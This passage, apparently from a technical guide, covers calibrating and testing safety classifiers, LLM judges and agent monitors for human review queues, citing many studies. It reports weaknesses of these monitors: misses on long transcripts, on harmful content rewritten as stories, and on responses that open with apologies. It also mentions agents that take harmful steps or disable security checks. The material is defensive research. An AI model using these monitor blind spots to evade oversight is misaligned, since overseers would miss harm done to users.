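Calibration matters when the team sets a fixed cutoff and expects it to correspond to a probability. Suppose the team wants to flag every output with at least a 10% chance of being a violation. If it treats the scores as probabilities and sets the cutoff at 0.1, it will flag 100,000 outputs, of which 0.85% are violations.

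Agreement with human graders also matters when outputs from different rankers share a queue. Suppose graders find violations in 4% of the outputs that a scam ranker scores at 0.8, and in 20% of those that a weapons ranker scores at 0.5. Sorting by raw score puts the scam cases first, although the weapons cases are five times as likely to be violations. The same problem arises with a single ranker whose scores are higher for some categories of harm than for others.

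A team that multiplies probability by severity needs calibrated probabilities as well. With weights of 1 for a minor violation and 100 for a critical one, an output with a 30% chance of being minor has an expected severity of 0.3. One with a 1% chance of being critical has an expected severity of 1, so it should be reviewed first. If the ranker underestimates that chance as 0.1%, the expected severity drops to 0.1 and the order reverses. Multiplying every probability by the same factor wouldn't change the order, but miscalibration is rarely so uniform.

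### Refitting the scores

Three common methods convert raw scores into better probabilities. Each learns a formula from human grades, which must be for outputs that the ranker didn't train on. Otherwise, the new probabilities will be too close to 0 and 1, according to *Probability calibration*, a guide from the software library scikit-learn.

Temperature scaling fits one number, T. It converts each score p to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), divides by T, and converts the result back to a probability. For example, a score of 0.99 has log odds of 4.60. With T = 3, these become 1.53, which converts back to 0.82. The team picks the T that gives the lowest log loss on its graded outputs. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) called temperature scaling the simplest method and found it was often the most effective. For *Safety-Flag*, a benchmark for content moderators, Hu (2026) fitted each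 temperature on about 700 graded items.

Temperature scaling can't correct the hypothetical ranker's scores. It can move a score toward or away from 0.5 but never past it, so it can't lower 0.8 to 0.04. With T = 3, it would also raise a score of 0.01 to 0.18, and 900,000 outputs score near 0.01.

Platt scaling fits two numbers, A and B, in the formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(A × f + B))

Here f is the ranker's raw output, such as the log odds. A stretches or compresses the scores, and B shifts them. With A = −0.947 and B = 4.49, the formula turns the service's average scores of 0.80 and 0.30 into 4% and 0.5%, the rates graders found. It turns 0.01 into 0.014%, close to the true 0.017%. The fit again minimises log loss, but the labels are softened slightly so that small samples don't produce extreme results. With 20 violations and 980 harmless outputs, a violation counts as 21/22, or 0.955, instead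 of 1, and a harmless output as 1/982 instead of 0.

Isotonic regression requires only that the probability of a violation never falls as the score rises, and it assumes no particular curve. The standard algorithm lists the graded outputs from lowest score to highest and marks each violation 1 and each harmless output 0. Each output starts as its own group. Wherever a group has a lower average than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two, repeating until no such pair is left. Every output then gets its group's average. If the marks are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the third and fourth outputs are in the wrong order, so both get 0.5.

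Those two outputs now tie. When violations are rare, a very large number of outputs can tie. Suppose 1,000 random outputs include one violation, which has the fifth-highest score. Isotonic regression gives the top five a probability of 20% and the other 995 a probability of zero. The same formula would leave about 5,000 of the week's outputs tied at 20% and 995,000 tied at zero. A team can preserve the original order by ranking outputs by their original scores and using the new values only as probabilities. Temperature and Platt scaling don't create these ties.

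Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*, compared Platt scaling and isotonic regression on eight classification problems, using calibration sets of 32 to 8,192 labelled cases. Platt scaling did better when the set had fewer than about 200 to 1,000 cases, depending on the model. With 1,000 or more cases, isotonic regression did as well or better.

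In their problems, 3% to 53% of the cases were positive, so a set of 1,000 contained at least about 30 positives. A random sample would need about 30,000 of the hypothetical service's outputs to include as many violations. A team with rare violations should therefore judge the size of its calibration set by the number of violations rather than the total, and it will usually need weighted sampling to find enough of them. According to the scikit-learn documentation, Platt scaling can also fit poorly when the classes are very unequal in size.

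Rankers trained on pairs of outputs always need a calibration step before anyone can read their scores as probabilities. In *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss*, Menon, Jiang and colleagues proposed training for order first and then applying isotonic regression.

### Correcting for a different base rate

Developers often train classifiers on sets where half the examples are violations, because violations are otherwise too rare for the model to learn much from. *Calibrate* (2022), which describes a tool for inspecting model probabilities, found that balancing the classes this way made predictions for the rare class severely overconfident. If the changed proportion of violations is the only problem, a team can correct the scores without new human grades for individual outputs.

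The correction is easiest with odds, the probability of a violation divided by the probability of no violation:

new odds = old odds × (odds of a violation in the traffic / odds of a violation in the training set)

Suppose a score of 0.8 is calibrated on a training set where half the outputs are violations. The score corresponds to odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4. In the service's traffic, 1 in 1,000 outputs is a violation, so the odds of a violation are 1/999 rather than 1. Multiplying 4 by 1/999 gives odds of about 0.004, so an output with this score has about a 0.4% chance of being a violation. An output would need a score of 0.999 to have an even chance.

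Graders found violations in 4% of the outputs that the invented ranker scored 0.8, ten times the rate for outputs scored 0.3. That would make sense if about 8% of the ranker's training examples had been violations. The odds in the training set would then be 0.087, and the correction would turn 0.8 into 4.4% and 0.3 into 0.49%, close to what graders found.

The correction multiplies every output's odds by the same number, so it never changes the order, but it magnifies small differences near the top of the scale. Scores of 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999 from the balanced set become 9%, 50% and 91%, so a system that rounds scores to two decimals before correcting them loses most of the important differences. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains that the correction doesn't change the size of an error in the log odds, but can enlarge or shrink the resulting error in the probability.

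The method needs an estimate of the current base rate, which has to come from random samples. If that estimate is twice the true rate, small corrected probabilities will also be about double what they should be. The method also assumes that violations and harmless outputs in the traffic each resemble those in the training set. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) states the same condition for medicine: a disease may become more or less common as long as it presents in the same way. If users find a new way to get scam letters written, or the policy changes what counts as a scam, the team needs new grades.

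### How well safety classifiers are calibrated

Studies of safety classifiers usually measure confidence in the verdict instead of the probability of a violation. If a classifier gives a 20% probability of a violation, its confidence in the verdict "safe" is 80%. The expected calibration error (ECE) compares this confidence with the share of verdicts that match the labels.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models (language models trained to screen prompts or responses) on 12 public datasets. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses. The researchers consider anything above 10% poor. Several models assigned 90% to 100% confidence to most of their verdicts.

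The results also depended on which model wrote the responses. The ECE of a guard called WildGuard ranged from 9.2% for one model's answers to jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) to 37.3% for another's. Part of that range may be noise, since each model supplied only a fraction of one dataset.

A further test suggests one cause. Liu and colleagues replaced each response with a blank space, which can't break any policy. Llama Guard 3 gave these blanks an average 62.9% probability of being safe after harmless prompts, but only 16.4% after harmful ones, so its score for a response partly measured the request. This does no harm in the case of the scam letter, where the request and the reply are both bad, but it would have caused a false alarm if the model had refused to write the letter.

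They then tried temperature scaling, fitting each temperature on one dataset of prompts and applying it everywhere. For responses, the average ECE fell for eight of the nine guards, but only by 0.5 to 3.3 points. It rose from 11.4% to 14.5% for the guard that had been best calibrated.

Hu fitted temperatures on half of a pooled test set, checked them on the other half, and got much larger improvements. The set had about 1,400 items from seven benchmarks, and half the items were harmful. All six general-purpose language models tested were overconfident, with ECEs from about 13% to 37%, and temperature scaling divided their ECEs by 2.8 to 6.0. Liu and colleagues tested guard models instead, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. But the gain was most likely larger because the temperatures were fitted on the same mix of items as the test, which is a strong reason for a team to grade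 its own traffic.

The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. At 9.0, the value for Llama 3.1 8B, a probability of 99% falls to about 62%. Because half of the benchmark is harmful, a service would also have to correct for its own base rate. At a base rate of 0.1%, the 62% becomes 0.17%, whereas the original 99% would become 9%.

OLMo 2 7B had the lowest ECE of the five models that Hu ranked, at 12.7%, but it missed 54% of the harmful items. Its ECE was 31% on harmful items and 6% on harmless ones, so a team should calculate ECE separately for each class. When people took over the half of the items where a model was least confident, Gemma 2 9B's error rate on the rest fell from 17.3% to 8.4%, but OLMo's was still 24.7%.

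Hu also asked each model to state its confidence from 1 to 10. Stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities for all six models, but token probabilities were better at ranking verdicts by how likely they were to be wrong. A team that has both should order outputs by token probability and then fit a calibration formula.

Dedicated guards were somewhat better calibrated than the general-purpose models. Their expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 13% on benchmarks that didn't overlap with their training data, compared with 20.5% for the general-purpose models. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an ECE of 8.75% for its own guard, LLaDA-Guard, the lowest in its comparison. It also measures the share of items that a guard gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest classifiers in the comparison, did substantially worse than LLaDA-Guard on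 both measures.

Recalibration can't fix every set of scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* compared a guard that gives only a label with one that reasons first. Rescaling the first guard's scores with a single temperature cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.3% to 1.5%. The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, and at a false-positive rate of 1% it kept only about a tenth of its recall. Recalibration wouldn't help the reasoning guard, because outputs with the same score stay tied under any increasing formula.

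### Confidence in LLM judges

LLM judges have the same tendency. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had judges choose the better of two texts and compared the judges' confidence with how often people agreed with them. GPT-4 Turbo matched the human choice in 72.4% of comparisons of chatbot answers, and the ECE of its token probabilities was 21.7%. The ECE for the much smaller Mistral 7B was 37.4%.

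A method called simulated annotators gives the judge the same pair five times, each time with a few example choices from a different human annotator, and averages the resulting probabilities. If the simulated annotators disagree, confidence is low. This cut the expected calibration error to 9.5% for GPT-4 Turbo and 7.5% for Mistral, but it requires five calls per comparison.

Later work confirms that a team shouldn't rely on a judge's confidence without checking it. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) accepted GPT-4's verdicts whenever its confidence was at least 85%, which would produce at least 85% agreement if the judge were calibrated. On two of four datasets, agreement was below 85% in every run. It is less clear whether a correction fitted on one task works on another, and *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that the earlier studies of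 judges' confidence it reviews hadn't tested this.

### A threshold that guarantees agreement

*Trust or Escalate* describes how to use a judge without assuming it is calibrated. The judge decides only the cases where its confidence is above a threshold, which a team sets so that people will agree with at least a chosen share of those decisions.

Suppose a team wants 90% agreement and has 500 cases with human labels. It starts with a very high threshold, such as 0.999, and counts the n cases that the judge would decide and the k where it disagrees with people. It then calculates a cautious upper limit for the true disagreement rate:

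upper limit = the largest rate R for which P(k or fewer disagreements in n cases) ≥ δ

The probability comes from the binomial distribution, and δ, here 10%, is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. If the upper limit is at most 10%, the team lowers the threshold a little and tests again. It stops at the first threshold that fails and keeps the last one that passed.

Even with no disagreements, the judge needs at least 22 decided cases to pass. At a lower threshold, it might decide 200 cases and disagree on 12. The observed rate is 6% and the upper limit is about 8.8%, so it passes. At a still lower threshold, it might decide 300 cases and disagree on 27. The upper limit is then about 11.5%, so it fails even though the observed rate of 9% would be acceptable, and the team goes back to the previous threshold. Testing thresholds in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure keeps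 the repeated tests from increasing the overall risk.

Jung and colleagues also arranged judges in a cascade, where a cheaper model hands any case it isn't confident about to a more expensive one. In 1,000 random splits of a dataset of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement with human graders, the cascade decided 55.7% of the cases and met the target in 90.8% of the splits, as expected from their choice of δ. When they used GPT-4 alone and relied on the observed disagreement rate instead of its upper limit, they met the target in only 47.5% of the splits.

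The guarantee assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample of the kind of cases the judge will later decide. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others, and still met the target more than 90% of the time. Users trying to fool the judge would violate it more severely. The guarantee also treats the majority view of human graders as correct, and graders tend to disagree about the cases left for people. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), which develops a similar method, leaves graded and subjective judgments to future work, so it does not cover severity grades.

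### High agreement with no violations found

Agreement is averaged over all the cases the judge decides, and in safety review nearly all of those cases are harmless. A judge that confidently called every output harmless would therefore pass a test requiring 90% or even 99% agreement with human graders.

The calibration set probably won't reveal the problem either, because a random sample of 500 of the service's outputs has a 61% chance of containing no violations. A guarantee of 99% agreement on 990,000 outputs would allow 9,900 mistakes, nearly ten times the number of violations. The certificate in *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) has the same limit, because it bounds the error rate across all the agent records that the system decides automatically. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) cautions that such guarantees do not certify correctness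 and that people should stay involved where the stakes are high.

A team that wants to let a judge clear outputs without human review should test only the outputs the judge clears, and set a limit on the violation rate that is low enough for rare harms. To be 90% confident that no more than 0.01% of cleared outputs are violations, people would have to grade about 23,000 of them, chosen at random, and find no violations. At that limit, a judge that cleared 990,000 outputs a week could still miss up to 99 violations a week.

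## Testing the ranker on unfamiliar outputs

A ranker that does well on its reference set may do much worse when the traffic changes, such as when the service adopts a new model, opens in another country, or lets the model work on a task for hours. A distribution shift is any difference between the outputs a ranker was trained or tested on and those it now scores. The probes in Gulati and Wunder's experiment, for example, ranked answers less well when the problems came from an unfamiliar collection.

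### A slice for each change

The team first lists how outputs in use will differ from the main reference set, such as in the model that writes them, language, topic, length and style. For each difference, it builds a slice, a set of graded outputs that differ from the reference set in that one respect. It then measures recall on every slice at the same cutoff.

Suppose the invented service plans to open in Brazil. The team takes 100 violations from its English reference set, 40 of which score at least 0.7, the current cutoff. It translates all 100 into Portuguese, and Portuguese speakers confirm that they are still violations. If only 25 of the translations reach the cutoff, recall has dropped from 40% to 25%. The topics and severity are the same in both sets, so they can't explain the drop. Translations won't include scams that exist only in Brazil, so the team should add real Brazilian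 outputs once it has some.

The cutoff has to stay the same because lowering it for the Portuguese slice could bring recall back to 40% and hide the problem. Harmless outputs also need checking at that cutoff. If Portuguese makes up 5% of the traffic and a tenth of its harmless outputs score above 0.7, about 5,000 of them will enter the queue each week and use up half the review budget.

Each slice needs around 100 violations, as before, and most will have to come from past incidents or deliberate tests. These slices can reveal, for example, lower recall in Portuguese than in English, but they can't be used to estimate recall across all traffic.

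The team should repeat the tests whenever the service changes its model, its ranker or the ranker's prompt. When the policy changes, people have to regrade the slices before repeating the tests, because some of the old grades will be wrong.

### Changes of style

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four open safety judges on 100 model responses from a public benchmark, half of them labeled harmful. A language model rewrote each response as bullet points, as a news report and as a story. People graded the rewritten versions without seeing the original labels, and their grades matched those labels in 99% to 100% of cases. The table gives the share of harmful responses that each judge missed.

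| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

The HarmBench classifier's miss rate rose the most, by 24 percentage points on stories. It missed 18 of 50 harmful responses instead of 6, a difference that chance would not easily explain. WildGuard's rise is less certain because it is based on five responses. Llama Guard 3 missed no more stories than originals, but its false-positive rate rose from 12% to 18%.

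The HarmBench classifier also raised fewer false alarms on stories, at 14% instead of 22%, so part of the change was a general tendency to call stories safe. Lowering every story's score equally would keep the stories in the same order relative to each other, but harmful stories would rank below less suspicious outputs in other styles, and reviewers might never reach them.

### Apologies and other surface cues

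A judge can also react to wording that has nothing to do with harm. Models often apologise when they refuse a dangerous request, so a judge may learn to rate outputs that contain an apology as safer, even when a harmful answer follows.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges on responses to 576 safety prompts. They added an apology to the start of each response and asked each judge whether the original or the apologetic version was safer. The two versions were otherwise identical, so the right answer was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the version with the apology. Its net preference was 97 points, on a scale where 0 means no bias and 100 means always choosing the apology. Most other judges also favoured apologies, but Command R preferred the version without one by 49 points, and the larger Command R Plus was almost unaffected.

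The effect was much smaller when the judges compared responses from two different models. Adding an apology to all of one model's responses raised its win rate by at most 15 points. The order of the two responses mattered more, shifting win rates by up to 29 points. Invented citations tended to make a response look less safe, while extra length and a friendly offer of help at the end made little difference.

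The second test is the better guide to a review queue because outputs there rarely differ only by an apology. The judges compared pairs, so the results don't show how far an apology would lower a single output's score. The judges date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may react differently.

The judges matched the human majority in 62% to 71% of comparisons, but those that matched it more often were not reliably less sensitive to surface cues. A judge can score well on a reference set by detecting apologies if most of the safe outputs in the set contain one.

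A team can run this test on its own ranker with little human work. It adds an apology to 100 known violations, scores them again and counts how many fall below the cutoff. It should also score the unchanged outputs twice, because a few may fall below the cutoff even without the apology. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts between identical runs, even with its randomness setting at zero.

### Judges near chance

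*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results than the style tests. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests to four open models, using five attack methods. Human graders scored 6,642 of the outputs from 1 (harmless) to 5 (fully harmful), and the researchers counted scores of 3 or more as harmful. They compared four safety judges with these grades on a set of 2,746 outputs, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs for each pairing of model and attack.

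The judges' average accuracy on this set was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a figure caption, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model. On requests with no special attack, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. A different cutoff wouldn't have helped much. On Llama's outputs, a judge called JailJudge had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack.

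Accuracy also depended on topic. When the researchers kept only the 41 requests on which the judges did best, average accuracy rose to 70%. They picked these requests using the same human grades, so 70% is probably somewhat optimistic for new outputs.

A judge's errors can change which attack seems most dangerous. In one comparison, the same attack had the highest success rate by the judge's count but the lowest after the researchers accounted for false alarms.

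### Hard test sets and ordinary traffic

Despite these poor results, the same judges might rank ordinary traffic better than chance, because people graded only outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. The researchers limited grading this way because most attacks fail, and grading thousands of obvious refusals would have used up their budget. As a result, every harmless output in the set was one of StrongREJECT's false alarms. By the paper's counts, there were 5,205 of these and 1,437 harmful outputs.

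A judge's measured accuracy can depend heavily on which outputs are used to test it. In an invented example, two judges each wrongly flag 500 of 10,000 harmless outputs, and 400 of those are the same outputs. The second judge also catches 90% of violations. On a balanced sample of all outputs, with as many violations as harmless outputs, it is right about 90% of the violations and 95% of the harmless outputs, so its accuracy is 92.5%. If people grade only what the first judge flagged, the second judge is right about only 100 of the 500 harmless outputs, or 20%. If it still catches 90% of the violations, its accuracy on a balanced sample is 55%.

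A balanced set of hard cases can therefore greatly overstate false alarms in ordinary traffic. It may understate misses, because nobody graded the violations that StrongREJECT failed to flag. The way the cases were selected could also explain some of the differences among attacks and among models.

The results are more relevant to the later stages of a cascade, which receive only what an earlier stage has passed on. A large judge that makes the same mistakes as the probe before it will remove few of the probe's false alarms. To evaluate the whole system, the team should measure the false-positive rate on a random sample of its own harmless outputs and use hard slices to look for weaknesses.

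Outputs that someone has optimised against a particular ranker can defeat it even if it passes all these tests.

### Changes of language and topic

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* used translation to check whether judges are consistent with themselves. GPT-4o Mini answered 300 questions that called for regulated advice, such as financial advice, or for automated decisions, such as whom to hire. It also answered 56 questions about violence and other overt harms. Google Translate put the questions and answers into five more languages, and six judges assessed every version.

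Krippendorff's alpha between a judge's safety verdicts in different languages ranged from 0.09 to 0.58 for the advice and decisions, and from 0.37 to 0.80 for the overt harms. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash called a Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked warnings, but called the English original safe. Rewriting the advice in English produced similar inconsistency, with alphas from 0.08 to 0.65. But some rewrites endorsed the answer more strongly than the original, so a changed verdict wasn't always a mistake.

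On English responses involving advice and decisions, the judges agreed with one another slightly less than chance would predict (alpha = −0.04), compared with an alpha of 0.60 on overt harms. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that an AI shouldn't give it. Haiku is in 5 of the 15 pairs of judges, so its strictness could account for much of the disagreement. The judges agreed far more on simple facts about the text, such as whether a response to a violent request was a refusal (alpha = 0.90).

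Raw agreement would have hidden most of these problems. Command A's verdicts matched across languages 98.7% of the time on advice and decisions, yet its alpha was 0.09 because nearly all its verdicts were the same. GPT-4o Mini gave the same verdict to all those responses in every language, so its alpha couldn't be calculated.

No people graded the responses, so the study measures consistency and can't show which judge was right. Machine translation may also have altered some meanings. Still, a review team whose users ask for financial advice shouldn't assume that results on violent content will apply to it. If the team's judges disagree about financial advice, the policy may need a clearer rule about which advice the model can give.

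### Long transcripts

Added length is one of the most damaging changes in recent tests. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short harmful texts inside harmless Wikipedia passages and tested 15 guardrail configurations on the combined texts, which ran from about 250 to 32,000 words. As the texts got longer, average recall on harmful texts fell by 50 percentage points, while accuracy on harmless texts hardly changed. WildGuard's recall fell from 86% to almost zero, but GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's fell only from 84% to 69%, so one model's results are a poor predictor of another's.

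To find the cause, the researchers also tried repeating the harmful text as filler. Average recall fell from 85% to 68% with the repeated text and from 76% to 25% with the Wikipedia passages. Most of the loss with Wikipedia filler therefore came from the harmful text making up a smaller share of the total, and less came from length alone. Wikipedia passages are an artificial filler, and a real agent's session may contain material that is harder to distinguish from a violation.

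Splitting a long text into pieces and checking each one improved results. But each piece adds another chance of a false alarm, as each repeated attempt did in Gao's test, so a team that splits texts has to set the cutoff using whole sessions.

Large general-purpose models have the same weakness on longer inputs. *Classifier Context Rot* (2026) tested Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 as monitors of coding agents. The models missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came first. Regular reminders of the task and checks at several points during the session partly restored detection.

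Length can also reverse the ranking. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) found in *Paranoid Monitors* that, in transcripts of more than 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave harmless sessions higher suspicion scores on average than malicious ones. The test used artificially lengthened versions of a single bank-transfer task, so the reversal may not be common. Where it happens, reviewers would start with the wrong sessions, and recalibrating the scores wouldn't help.

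A team that monitors agents needs slices of the reference set that cover the transcript lengths its agents reach. If the longest transcript in the set has 5,000 words, the measured recall is weak evidence of the ranker's recall on sessions that last all day.

### Why a panel of judges may not help

Combining several judges helps only to the extent that they make different errors. Suppose three judges each miss 200 of the invented service's 1,000 violations, and the system flags an output when at least two judges flag it.

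If the judges err independently, the chance that at least two miss a given violation is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104. The panel would then miss 104 of the 1,000 violations on average, about half as many as a single judge. If all three judges miss the same 200, the panel also misses 200.

Suppose instead that half of each judge's misses are shared, so all three miss the same 100 violations and each independently misses another 100 of the remaining 900. The panel then misses the shared 100 and about 31 others. Adding more judges with the same blind spot could nearly eliminate the 31, but the panel would still miss the 100. Flagging an output when any one judge does would also miss them, and it would add false alarms.

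A standard formula expresses the overlap as an effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The effective number of judges is n when ρ is 0, because one judge's mistakes give no information about another's, and falls to 1 when ρ is 1, because the judges always err together.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. Ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation (ρ) of 0.21, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had a ρ of 0.60 on 300 pairs from a safety dataset, which makes them equivalent to about 1.4. Their majority vote was right on 68%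 of the pairs, no better than their average individual accuracy of 71%.

Frontier models shared fewer errors with small open models than with one another. Adding five small models to a panel of six frontier models raised the effective number on the safety pairs from 2.0 to 3.1, and the accuracy of its majority vote from 67% to 71%. But a higher effective number doesn't guarantee better verdicts. On a general dataset where the frontier models were far more accurate, the three-model panel was right on 93.3% of pairs and the mixed panel of 11 on 91.5%.

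Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much shared errors can reduce the accuracy of a majority vote. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Their majority was right on 72% of 1,000 items, compared with about 94% in a simulation of independent judges with similar error rates. The best single model scored 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. A third of the items were those on which human annotators disagreed most, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. These weren't safety judgments, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found that judges could agree almost unanimously about the outputs for a request and still contradict the human graders.

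Before paying for a panel, the team should test every candidate judge on the same graded violations and count the violations that all of them miss. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant chose three judges partly because they had opposing biases. This panel was less sensitive to surface cues than panels chosen only by model size, but apologies and the order of the responses still affected it. A human grader, a probe or a simple rule based on account history may add more than another language model.

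### When the scores change

After launch, the team will see the distribution of scores shift. More flags might mean more violations, or the ranker might be scoring the same kinds of output higher. Results from Eiras and colleagues show that a count of flags can be misleading. The HarmBench classifier flagged 55 of the 100 original responses but only 39 of the same responses rewritten as stories. The number of flags fell by 29%, while the number of harmful responses stayed at 50.

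When the flag rate changes, the team can start by rescoring a fixed set of old outputs. If their scores have changed, the ranker has changed, perhaps because a provider updated the model behind it. Otherwise, the traffic has changed. The team can then compare scores within each language, model and topic, because growth in one high-scoring group can raise the overall flag rate even if scores within every group stay the same.

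Neither check shows whether there are more violations, so people have to grade new outputs. Suppose the number of outputs scoring at least 0.7 doubles from 10,000 to 20,000 a week. The table shows two possible explanations.

| | Before | More violations | Inflated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs scoring 0.7 or more | 10,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Share that are violations | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| Violations among them | 400 | 800 | 400 |

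The team draws 1,000 of the 20,000 at random and has people grade them under the same policy as before. It can expect about 40 violations in the first case and 20 in the second. The 95% Wilson intervals would be about 3.0% to 5.4% and 1.3% to 3.1%, so the sample will usually distinguish the two cases. It uses a tenth of the weekly budget. Grading only the highest-scoring outputs wouldn't work, because the violation rate at the very top could differ from the rate across the band.

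The team also needs a random sample from below the cutoff. In the second case, 400 violations above the cutoff could mean that nothing has changed, or that there are more violations and the ranker now gives many of them low scores. When flags fall, as they did with the stories, this sample matters even more because the missing violations may be below the cutoff. The team may again have to combine several weeks of samples.

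The size of a change is a better trigger for these checks than its statistical significance. With a million outputs a week, a rise in the flag rate from 1.00% to 1.05% is statistically significant but adds only 500 outputs to the weekly queue. A small overall change can hide a large one in a single language or topic, so the team should set a separate trigger for each language and topic.

If the new grades show that violations still rank as high as before and only the scores have changed, recalibrating the scores is enough. If violations now rank lower, the team has to retrain or replace the ranker, using graded examples from the new traffic.

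## When a well-ordered queue still fails the reviewers

Recall at the review budget doesn't measure whether reviewers recognise the violations that reach them, whether anyone can still prevent the harm, or whether the team learns anything from another copy of a familiar case. *Towards a Better Modqueue* (2024), a paper on moderation queues in online communities, lists six aims: efficiency (including urgency), workload, the moderators' well-being, accuracy, fairness and agreement. A ranker with high recall can still serve most of these aims badly.

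### Likely violations and useful reviews

Suppose the invented service's ranker estimates a 90% chance that a month-old scam letter is a violation and a 50% chance that a letter written an hour ago is one. The old letter comes first in the queue, although the service has already closed the account it came from and a reviewer can do almost nothing about it.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose a different order:

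review value = r × c × h / q

Here r is the probability that an output is wrong, c is how readily a reviewer could correct it (from 0 to 1), h is the severity of the error and q is the cost of the review. A safety team could define c as the share of the harm that a response can still prevent. With invented numbers, the formula works like this:

| Output | r | c | h | q (minutes) | Value per minute |
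|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month-old scam letter, account closed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | 0.030 |
| Scam letter written an hour ago | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 3 | 0.133 |
| Long agent session that may have leaked data | 0.9 | 0.8 | 3 | 60 | 0.036 |

The recent letter now comes first. These values are expected benefits only if the probabilities are calibrated and the ratios between severity weights are meaningful. Park and colleagues don't claim that their numbers meet these conditions.

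The test used 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. Half were correct, and the other half contained deliberate errors, such as an altered number or an overstated claim. The review budget was 20%, or 144 answers.

Ordering by risk left 60.5% of the wrong answers unread, and ordering by review value left 60.0%. The lowest possible figure was 60%, because 144 readings can cover at most 40% of 360 errors. The researchers counted an error as removed only if it was in the queue and a fixed rule could correct it from the published data. The queue ordered by risk contained about 43 of these correctable errors, and the queue ordered by value contained about 102, so 88.1% of the wrong answers remained after the first review and 71.6% after the second.

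The size of this gain depends heavily on how the researchers built the test. They wrote the errors themselves, and the type of error largely determined both c and whether the error counted as correctable. Altered numbers had a c of 1 and were always correctable, while overstated claims had a c of 0.09 and never were. A queue that favours a high c was therefore almost certain to contain more correctable errors. When the researchers raised the assumed values behind c by 0.2, the advantage disappeared (88.8% remained, against 88.1% for risk alone). No people reviewed the answers, so the test doesn't show what a human reviewer would have corrected.

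The value-ordered queue also raised the severity-weighted share of error left unread from 54.9% to 66.8%. In the run that the researchers broke down by type, the queue included 93% of the altered numbers and none of the overstated claims. A safety team could make the same mistake by closing hundreds of spam accounts while nobody opens the slow investigation of an agent that may have disabled a security check. It is easy to set c too low in such cases, because a reviewer who can't undo the damage may still help developers prevent it next time. Requiring a minimum recall for the gravest violations limits the risk.

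A team can check for this problem by counting how many confirmed violations lead to a response. If reviewers confirm 400 violations and only 60 lead to a suspension, a warning or a change to the model, either the queue prioritises cases that nobody can act on or the team has too few people to act on them. Recording these outcomes takes staff time. The records also cover only outputs that reviewers read, so estimates of c based on them have the same selection problem as training labels from the queue.

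### Flags that come too early or too late

When an agent is working, there may be only a few minutes to prevent harm. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured whether monitors raise their first flag during that time. They tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts. The harmful transcripts involved either prompt injection or a user who had split a harmful goal into steps that looked innocent.

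The paper defines a harm window for each harmful transcript. The window opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it takes the action that completes the goal. In the paper's main example, the window runs from message 25 to message 68. A monitor scores 1 if its first flag falls inside the window and 0 if the flag comes earlier, later or never. The average score over all harmful transcripts is the share in which the first flag falls inside the window.

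The table shows the results of four monitors on goals split into steps. All four used the language model Gemma 4 26B, with thresholds that allowed false alarms on at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUROC | Harmful transcripts flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message; the agent's action | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| Whole conversation; the tasks taken together | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
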